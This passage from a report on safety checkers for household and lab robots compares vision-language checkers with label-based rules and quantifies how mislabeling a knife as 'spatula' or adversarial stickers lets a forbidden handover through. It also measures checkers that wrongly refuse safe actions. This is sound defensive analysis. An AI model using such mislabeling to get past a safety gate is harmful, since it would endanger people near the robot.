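A checker that approved everything would answer 200 of the 300 questions correctly, for an ordinary accuracy of 66.7% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Cosmos3-Super came close to doing this. It detected 2 of the 100 hazards, with an ordinary accuracy of 65.3% and a balanced accuracy of 49.5%.

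The best of the ten, GPT-6.1 Sol, detected 71 hazards and raised 50 false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 73.0%. Safe-Guard, a small network that Shan and colleagues trained on about 22,000 labeled examples, detected 94 hazards and raised 10 false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 94.5%. Its inputs are the images, the robot's state, the commands and a generated picture of how the scene will look afterwards, so it doesn't use object names either.

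Twenty-one of the questions concern a robot cutting a vegetable beside a person. The hazardous and safe versions use the same cutting motion and differ in where the person's hand is.

| Model | Hazardous cuts detected (of 7) | Safe cuts flagged (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 each | 14 each |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7 | 13 |
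| Kimi K3 | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7 | 2 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 0 | 0 |
| Safe-Guard, earlier version | 7 | 0 |

Seven models flagged every hazard but also flagged nearly all the safe cuts. Shan and colleagues conclude that these models respond to the knife and not to the position of the hand. A robot with such a checker would wrongly refuse so many cuts that it could hardly prepare food with anyone nearby. A crude rule against using a knife when a person is present would make the same mistake, so these models gained little from the details in the image that a list of labels would have left out.

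Safe-Guard's perfect score on these questions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the person's hand rests on the cutting board in every hazardous version and in none of the safe ones. The network could have learned to flag any hand on a board. Its developers' full dataset contains only 126 hazardous examples with a sharp object near a hand or an animal, and they describe their results for this category as preliminary.

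Many of the general models' other failures had little to do with identifying objects. In one group of questions, the commands were joint angles for two arms, and the model had to work out where the arms would move. Only the GPT models detected more than 5 of the 17 collisions in this group. When the researchers added predicted images, a drawing of the gripper's path, the task description, the rules and a few worked examples, GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy on the whole test rose from 72.5% to 81.0%.

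Much of Safe-Guard's advantage also comes from having trained on the same tasks. On a sample from four tasks that were not in its training data, it scored 77.0%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-6 Astra with the extra inputs. GPT-6 Astra detected 43 of the 57 hazards and Safe-Guard detected 36, but GPT-6 Astra also flagged 27% of the safe actions, compared with 9% for Safe-Guard.

### How much the checker uses the picture

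HazardArena has 51 hazardous tasks, including moving a knife toward a crawling baby. Chen and colleagues pair hazardous tasks with safe versions that need the same kind of movement in the same setting. The two versions differ in the wording of the instruction and in which object goes with which target. For example, a robot might put a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a cooktop in the unsafe one. If it completes the safe version but not the unsafe one, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

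The researchers used the pairs to test vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into arm movements. In tests on a real arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby, a model called π0 that had trained only on safe tasks completed 89% of the safe handovers to the baby and 82% of the dangerous ones. After further training with examples of refusal, it completed 83% of the safe handovers and 0% of the dangerous ones. In simulation, however, most of the dangerous actions that remained after this training occurred in a group of tasks that included handovers to a baby.

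A checker can often tell the two versions apart without the image, because the instruction changes along with the objects. Chen and colleagues tested two VLMs as checkers, giving them the text, the image or both. The last column of the table is calculated from their rates.

| Checker | Input | Unsafe actions refused | Safe actions refused | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and text | 83.3% | 13.8% | 85% |
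| | Text only | 91.6% | 25.0% | 83% |
| | Image only | 24.2% | 12.6% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image and text | 86.7% | 15.0% | 86% |
| | Text only | 100% | 30.4% | 85% |
| | Image only | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Adding the image to the text raised balanced accuracy by only one or two points. It roughly halved the wrong refusals but increased the wrong approvals. Checkers did poorly with the image alone, which is less surprising, since a picture of a kitchen does not show what the robot is about to do.

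A checker that judges the image can still receive a wrong label through the instruction text. If a planner has a knife listed as "spatula" and sends the instruction "hand the spatula to the child", a checker that relies mainly on the words would probably approve it. Chen and colleagues did not test instructions that name the wrong object, so it is unclear how often the image would override the text.

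LBJ-Bench provides some evidence on this. One set of its instructions replaced the names of dangerous objects with vague descriptions such as "the brown shape". Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra still refused in 92% to 100% of the scenes where they had refused the original wording, so they must have identified the objects from the image. The figure was 36% for GPT-6 Luna and 17% for Kimi K3. A false name may be harder to overcome than a vague description, because it gives the model a specific wrong answer.

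The HazardArena checker also made errors that better recognition would not fix. Qwen3-VL-32B rejected 93% of the actions that could injure a person, but none of those that would destroy property, such as throwing a gold ring in the bin. In the published example, it allowed the robot to discard valuables because it classified the act as harmless.

### Not seeing a hazard and not understanding it

In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems by giving models the same scene as a picture and as a correct scene graph. Their dataset has 1,207 generated images of laboratories, some with hazards such as a chemical spill or missing eye protection. A language model turned a written scenario into a graph, and an image generator drew the graph.

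The study scored seven VLMs by F₁, which combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of hazards detected:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives the results for five of them. The graphs in these tests list objects, their states and their relations, but omit the full graphs' tags for inherent dangers, such as "flammable".

| Model | Image only | Image, writing its own graph first | Correct graph only | Image and correct graph |
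|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.62 from the image and 0.94 from the graph. It evidently had most of the safety knowledge it needed, and lost much more by misreading the image than by misjudging the scene described in the graph. The Gemini models showed the same pattern with a smaller gap. All of these models also did slightly worse with the image and the correct graph together than with the graph alone.

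The graphs give the models more help than an ordinary object detector would. They contain only the key objects and relations, so the model does not have to pick out a spill from a crowded bench, and an entry for an object's state may almost name the hazard. Part of the gap therefore exists because the relevant facts were selected in advance. The images used are also probably easier than the full set, especially for Gemini 3 Pro. It checked which pictures matched their graphs and rejected some that clearly showed a hazard in fine detail, such as torn gloves.

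Asking a model to write its own graph before judging raised the scores of the three weaker models in the table by 0.08 to 0.10 and made almost no difference to the Gemini models. Training had a larger effect. Chakraborty and colleagues rewarded small models for writing a graph and then giving the right verdict, and trained them to focus on the relevant part of the image. On held-out generated images, the F₁ score of Qwen3.5-2B rose from 0.35 to 0.81. On a small set of real photographs, its recall rose from 0.08 (1 of 13 hazards) to 0.54 (7 of 13). It raised no false alarms on the 8 safe photographs.

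### Direct judgment or explicit labels

The main argument for direct judgment is that a label-based checker gives the same verdict on two scenes with the same labels, even if only one is dangerous. The label "box cutter" does not show whether the blade is out, and "knife in gripper" does not show whether the handle or the blade points towards the person. Developers can add such details to a scene graph, but they have to think of each one in advance. A VLM that sees the image could in principle detect a danger that nobody listed. Gemini 4 Argon's results on the cutting questions show that a general model can use a hand's position, although most of the other models did not.

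Explicit labels make errors easier to find. Engineers can measure how often the detector misses knives and, separately, how often the rule gives the wrong verdict when the labels are right. They can also change one label and observe the effect. With a direct checker, they can test only the whole system, and the checker's written reasons may not reveal the cause of an error. Safe-Guard gives a risk score for each motor command, so it indicates when the danger will arise but not which object is involved.

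Checkers also differ in speed. Qwen3-VL-32B took about 3 seconds to answer each query in HazardArena. HazardArena therefore called it at the start of a task and about every 20 control steps, and used the last answer in between, so the verdict can be out of date if a child walks in, as with RoboGuard's slow checks. The general models in the WAtcher test took a median of 21 to 48 seconds per request with all the extra inputs, while Safe-Guard added 32 milliseconds to each decision.

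Running a small model continuously and a larger one only in uncertain cases can reduce the delay. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor in *HomeSafe-Bench*. The small model rates each frame green, yellow or red, and the larger model receives the video only after a yellow rating. If the small model misses a knife and rates the frame green, the larger model never examines that frame. This failure is realistic, since the paper reports that current VLMs often miss critical objects in its 438 videos of unsafe robot behaviour.

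On this evidence, direct judgment is more useful as a second check than as a replacement for labels. If the graph lists a spatula and a VLM detects a knife, the robot can stop and ask the user. None of these studies tested such a check. It would work best if the VLM received the image without the graph or the planner's name for the object, because a VLM given the word "spatula" may repeat it.

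## How often a wrong label changes the verdict

The failure rates for stickers, patches and look-alikes count wrong names, not wrong approvals. If a detector calls a knife "scissors", a rule about sharp objects still applies. A checker that has lost the label "knife" may also refuse for some other reason, such as a second camera that detects the blade. When an action is forbidden, the chance that mislabeling leads to its approval is therefore a product:

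$$P(\text{wrong approval through mislabeling})=P(\text{lost})\times P(\text{approved}\mid\text{lost})$$

"Lost" means the scene graph lacks a label the rule needs, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a detector loses the knife's label in 10% of cases, and in 60% of those nothing else makes the checker refuse. The checker then approves the forbidden action in 6% of all cases.

A checker can also approve a forbidden action when every label is right, as RoboGuard did when its language model wrote faulty constraints. These reasoning errors add a second term:

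$$P(\text{wrong approval})=P(\text{lost})\,P(\text{approved}\mid\text{lost})+P(\text{kept})\,P(\text{approved}\mid\text{kept})$$

RoboGuard let through 2.3% of harmful plans in its developers' simulated tests, where the labels were correct. That rate is an estimate of the last factor only.

### Three calculations

The rule against having a sharp object near a child applies only if the robot recognises both the object and the child. If it recognises knives 90% of the time and children 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the rule applies in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the cases it should cover. If the errors are not independent, the figure could fall to 80%, when the robot never misses both at once, or rise to 90%, when it always misses both together. Adding a condition can lower the figure further. If the robot also judges "near" correctly only 90% of the time, independently of the other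 errors, the rule applies in 73% of cases.

Overlap matters far more when a robot views the same object several times. Suppose each view has an 85% chance of revealing a hazard, the share of unsafe areas that CORE's VLM identified in test images. The chance of missing the hazard after three views depends on how the robot combines them.

| How the robot combines three views | Missed, independent errors | Missed, all views fail together |
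|---|---|---|
| It refuses if any view shows the hazard | 0.34% | 15% |
| It accepts the majority | 6.1% | 15% |
| It keeps only the newest label | 15% | 15% |

The 0.34% is 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15. Real robots will usually fall somewhere between the two columns. If the hazard is unrecognisable from every angle in 5% of scenes and the remaining errors are independent, the best policy in the table misses 5.1%, and extra views could not bring that below 5%. Software can also correlate the errors by storing a label and reusing it, as the robot that Iranmanesh and Liu tested did. Refusing on any sighting also increases false alarms. If each view reports a hazard that isn't there 2% of the time, three independent views raise the false-alarm rate to 5.9%.

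The effect of a wrong label depends on how broad the rule is. In an invented example, a detector labels 100 knives, and the robot should refuse to hand over any of them.

| Label | Knives | Rule names only knives | Rule covers all sharp objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| knife | 85 | Refusal | Refusal |
| scissors | 6 | Approval | Refusal |
| spatula | 5 | Approval | Approval |
| none | 4 | Approval | Approval |
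| **Wrong approvals** | | **15** | **9** |

The broader rule prevents six of the 15 wrong approvals. It would not stop an attacker who can reliably change the label "knife" to "spatula", because the average over ordinary errors would not apply to deliberate ones.

### Experiments that record the verdict

We know of no published experiment that measures this directly by making a detector mislabel a dangerous object, passing the label to a rule checker and recording whether the checker approves the action. The closest comparison applies one rule to both true and detected information, but about people rather than objects.

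*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* uses video of pedestrians with hand-marked positions. The researchers placed simulated, stationary robots in two scenes, Zara01 and Hotel. Each robot had to stop if a pedestrian came within half a metre. The researchers applied this rule to the marked positions and then to positions from a camera-based detector and tracker. If the tracker had no position for someone, the robot did not stop for that person. A missed danger counts as a wrong approval, and an unnecessary stop counts as a wrong refusal.

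| Positions and rule | Missed dangers, Zara01 | Unnecessary stops, Zara01 | Missed dangers, Hotel | Unnecessary stops, Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, full distance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detected, full distance | 56.7% | 0.5% | 77.5% | 0.3% |
| Detected, sideways distance only | 38.8% | 5.8% | 70.6% | 3.5% |
| Detected, full distance with a margin | 37.9% | 3.3% | 65.2% | 3.4% |

The rule made no mistakes when given the marked positions. When given the detected positions, it missed 56.7% of the dangers in Zara01 and 77.5% in Hotel. Missing positions accounted for 33.0 percentage points of the misses in Zara01 and 64.2 in Hotel, and wrong positions accounted for the rest.

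The paper also separates the effect of perception from that of the rule. It measures how much each change adds to the missed dangers, once with the other change already made and once without it, and takes the average. For the sideways rule in Zara01, this gives:

$$\text{perception}=\tfrac12\big[(56.7-0)+(38.8-0)\big]\approx 47.8\qquad \text{rule}=\tfrac12\big[(0-0)+(38.8-56.7)\big]\approx -8.9$$

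Perception errors added about 48 points, and the more cautious rule removed about nine. The margin in the last row of the table makes the robot stop earlier when the position estimate is uncertain. When the researchers counted everyone around each robot together, the margin cut missed dangers in Zara01 from 40.6% to 15.1%, but it also raised the share of time robots spent stopped needlessly from 1.1% to 11.7%.

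These rates are too high to apply to a household robot, because the cameras looked down on outdoor walkways and the detector found only 43% of pedestrians in one scene and 26% in the other. The experiment is still good evidence that a rule that scores perfectly when given true information can fail most of the time when given information from a detector.

In the laboratory test by Chakraborty and colleagues, VLMs also had lower F₁ scores when they wrote their own scene graph than when they received the correct one. But F₁ combines missed dangers and false alarms, so the gap does not show how many dangerous scenes the models passed as safe.

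Wu and colleagues edited their scene graphs by hand to corrupt the information given to a checker. Each edit left a contradiction or a gap that the reasoner could find, and none gave a dangerous object a believable harmless name.

*CORNAV* (2026), which describes a navigation system for robots on construction sites, comes closer to that case. Playing the part of a careless operator, the researchers marked four hazardous work zones as "soft", meaning that the robot could enter them if necessary, but the notes attached to each zone described the hazard accurately. In all eight repetitions, a language model that read the notes changed all four to "hard" and left four harmless zones soft. The check worked because the notes were a second, correct source of information, which a detector that mistakes a knife for a spatula doesn't provide.

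### Why published rates cannot be multiplied

There is no direct measurement of how often a wrong label changes the verdict, and multiplying published figures does not give a valid estimate. Stickers fooled the modified HomeRobot in 67.8% of eligible episodes, and 2.3% of harmful plans got past RoboGuard, which gives a product of 1.6%. But the 2.3% applies when the labels are right. If a knife is labeled a spatula, RoboGuard's rules give no grounds for refusing the plan, so the correct second factor could be close to 100%.

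The definitions don't match either. Most of the successful sticker attacks ended with the robot holding a harmless sticker, and the patch failure rates include misplaced boxes that would not affect a rule about a child's presence. Both studies also left many cases out of their rates.

Even two rates from the same robot can mislead if both vary from scene to scene. Suppose that half of all kitchens are tidy and half are cluttered, with these invented rates:

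| Kitchen | Label lost | Approved once the label is lost | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Cluttered | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Average | 60% | 50% | 39% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 30%, but the true rate is 39%, because the attack works best in the kitchens with the least backup.

A developer can avoid these problems by measuring both factors in the same scenes. The developer can measure the second factor without an attack by changing "knife" to "spatula" in a correct scene graph, running the checker and counting the approvals.

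### Designs that limit the damage

The next table shows how several designs would respond when a robot is about to hand a knife to a child. These responses follow from the rules and are not test results. The allow list permits a handover only if the robot has identified the object as harmless or the recipient as an adult.

| Design | Knife has no name | Knife named "scissors" | Knife named "spatula" | Child not detected |
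|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against knives near children | Approves | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Rule against all sharp objects near children | Approves | Refuses | Approves | Approves |
| Allow list | Refuses | Refuses | Approves | Refuses |
| Limits on force and speed | Approves | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Second recogniser | Refuses if it finds the knife | Refuses if it finds the knife | Refuses if it finds the knife | Refuses if it finds the child |
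| Asking a person when a label is missing | Asks | Approves | Approves | Approves |

#### Allow lists

Most of the checkers described so far use a deny list, which permits anything that does not match a known hazard. Chakraborty and colleagues' instructions to their models are an explicit example. They tell the model not to assume a hazard because information is missing, and to classify a scene as non-hazardous if the graph does not state a clear danger. An allow list reverses the default. If *H* is the set of hazardous names and *S* the set of harmless ones:

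$$\text{deny list: approve if label}\notin H\qquad\qquad\text{allow list: approve if label}\in S$$

An allow list and a deny list differ only for objects in neither set, including unlabeled objects. "Spatula" is in the allowed set *S*, so an allow list gives no protection against a knife mislabeled as a spatula. An allow list also has to account for what containers hold. A robot that may hand over any basket could deliver one with a knife inside, so the list would have to specify "a basket that the robot has confirmed is empty".

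*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on a simulated robot that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a base on the Moon. A planner proposes actions, and separate software approves or blocks them. Some actions are irreversible, such as handing over cargo, which then locks into place. The lenient policy allows an action unless a required condition is known to be false, while the strict policy allows it only if every required condition is known to be true. The paper's own method applies the strict policy to irreversible actions and the lenient one to everything else.

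With accurate sensors, their method carried out no hazardous actions in 21,000 trials, while the lenient policy carried out hazardous actions in about 7% of them. Missing information caused most of the lenient policy's errors. In 1,405 of the 2,033 trials with a hazardous action, the robot had never checked the condition that turned out to be false. A false inventory entry caused the hazardous action in only 12.

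The researchers then made the sensors return wrong values at random. With their method, the robot still took no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%. It took two in 1,000 trials at an error rate of 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. The rates stayed low because a wrong reading causes harm only if it concerns a condition for an irreversible action. But the errors were independent, whereas an attacker would target the readings of those conditions. The robot identified cargo by machine-readable codes, which it misread 0.57% of the time, but household objects such as kitchen knives don't carry such codes.

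The extra checks add fairly little time. A typical run with Huang and colleagues' method took 1.10 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times when the robot had to verify the conditions for every action. Verifying everything also caused deadlocks, because the robot needed an empty gripper to read a code but could not put down what it was holding until it had confirmed that a shelf was free. A household robot could likewise use the strict policy for handing objects to people and the lenient one for actions it can undo.

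#### Broad hazard classes

A rule that covers all sharp objects gives the same verdict when the robot mistakes one sharp object for another, and it takes very little computation. However, it also makes the robot refuse harmless requests, such as giving a child a pair of blunt craft scissors. We know of no study that measured how these refusals increase as a rule gets broader. The developer can limit them by applying the broad rule only in a narrow situation, such as handovers to children, so that the robot can still pass scissors to an adult.

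#### Limits that need no labels

Some protections, such as a cap on the arm's speed, work whatever the robot calls an object. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, which limits the force, pressure and energy of contact with the human body. A constant speed cap slows the robot even when nobody is nearby. Halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter but doubles the travel time.

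These limits cannot stop a robot from handing over a knife slowly and gently, and contact with the blade may be unsafe even within them. An arm that presses with a force of 10 newtons through one square centimetre of a rounded gripper exerts a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. If the same force acts through a blade that touches the skin along two centimetres of an edge 0.1 millimetres wide, the pressure is 500 newtons per square centimetre. To apply a pressure limit correctly, the robot must know that it is holding something with an edge, so it needs either a label or an accurate measurement of the object's shape.

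Filters that keep a robot away from people and obstacles also depend on sensors. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) describes tests that add noise or delay to the distances a collision filter receives, without changing any object's label.

#### A second recogniser

A second recogniser is the only design in the table that can recover the true name after the first has labelled the knife a spatula. It helps less the more often the two make the same mistakes. If one misses 15% of knives and the other misses 20%, the share missed by both is 3% when their errors are independent, but 15% when the second misses every knife that the first does. If the robot refuses whenever either recogniser reports a hazard, it also refuses on false alarms from either one. False-alarm rates of 5% and 10% would combine to 14.5% if independent.

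Kim and colleagues, in their paper on modular safety guardrails, warn that models from different sources can share training data and design choices, so they may fail together. A sensor that works on another principle would probably add more than a second model. For example, a depth camera could measure a thin edge, and a word printed on the handle would not change the measurement.

#### Asking a person

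Wu and colleagues' system prompts the user for any missing fact that a rule needs. With correct labels, it refused 20.2% of safe tasks, compared with 16.5% for a planner with no checker. Wrong refusals rose further, to 33.0%, when the checker reported that a plan was invalid without giving the reason, because the planner abandoned tasks that it could have replanned.

Asking questions helps only if the robot has a reason to ask, and a confident label of "spatula" gives it none. Developers could provide one by also passing the runner-up label to the checker. In the earlier example, "spatula" scored 0.31 and "knife" 0.29. A margin that small could trigger a question whenever either label is on the hazard list.

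Asking also takes time and requires someone suitable to answer. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, approval from Earth took about five minutes. A household robot would get a faster reply, but the child might be the only person available to answer.

### The argument for modular guardrails

Kim and colleagues argue that several of these protections must run together. If safety depends only on training, nothing stops the robot when the model fails in an unfamiliar situation. Adding a single check is not enough either, because a collision filter cannot recognise a dangerous handover, and a language model that can recognise one is too slow to prevent a collision. They propose a layer that monitors perception, plans and movements for problems, followed by one gate that accepts or rejects plans and another that corrects movements. Every command must pass through the gates, and this guardrail should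 share no training or internal parameters with the models it monitors. Engineers could then test or replace each part separately.

A group that includes Zachary Ravichandran, one of CORE's developers, reached a similar conclusion in *Science Robotics*. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports that the group recommends clearer rules for the models, training data that covers safety, and checks at several stages. Hamed Hassani, a co-author, said that "safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end."

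Adding checks helps against a wrong label only if the checks use separate evidence about the object. Three checks that each let through 10% of dangerous actions would together let through 0.1% if their errors were independent. If all three take the wrong label "spatula" from the same scene graph, the second and third give no extra protection against that error.

In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that safe parts do not necessarily make a safe system, because small errors in perception grow as they pass through planning and movement, and because systems rarely pass on how uncertain they are. Feng and colleagues also think it is not enough to analyse each component separately. If a detector passes on "spatula" without its close runner-up, "knife", every later component could work perfectly and the robot would still hand over the knife.

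Kim and colleagues' proposal partly answers this objection. They want the monitoring layer to pass on its uncertainty in a form the gates can use, such as a region where a person might be, instead of a single score. They also acknowledge that separate gates can make a robot too cautious. If three gates each wrongly and independently refuse 5% of harmless actions, the robot refuses 14.3% of them.

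In their example of a solution, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children might freeze the robot with the pan still in its gripper, which is also dangerous. If the two gates work together, the first lets the robot continue as long as the second can keep it one metre from the child, instead of the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision. But this works only if the robot has recognised both the child and the hot pan. If it has listed the pan as cold, it will keep only 0.3 metres away.

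The case for modular guardrails rests mainly on reasoning and examples like this one. Kim and colleagues report no experiment comparing a modular guardrail with a single check. In *SoK*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use large AI models. They found gaps in evaluation and mismatches between threats and defences that are hard to identify by studying one part of a robot at a time. The objections are therefore a better reason to test the whole chain, from camera image to verdict, with some labels deliberately wrong, than to go back to a single check.
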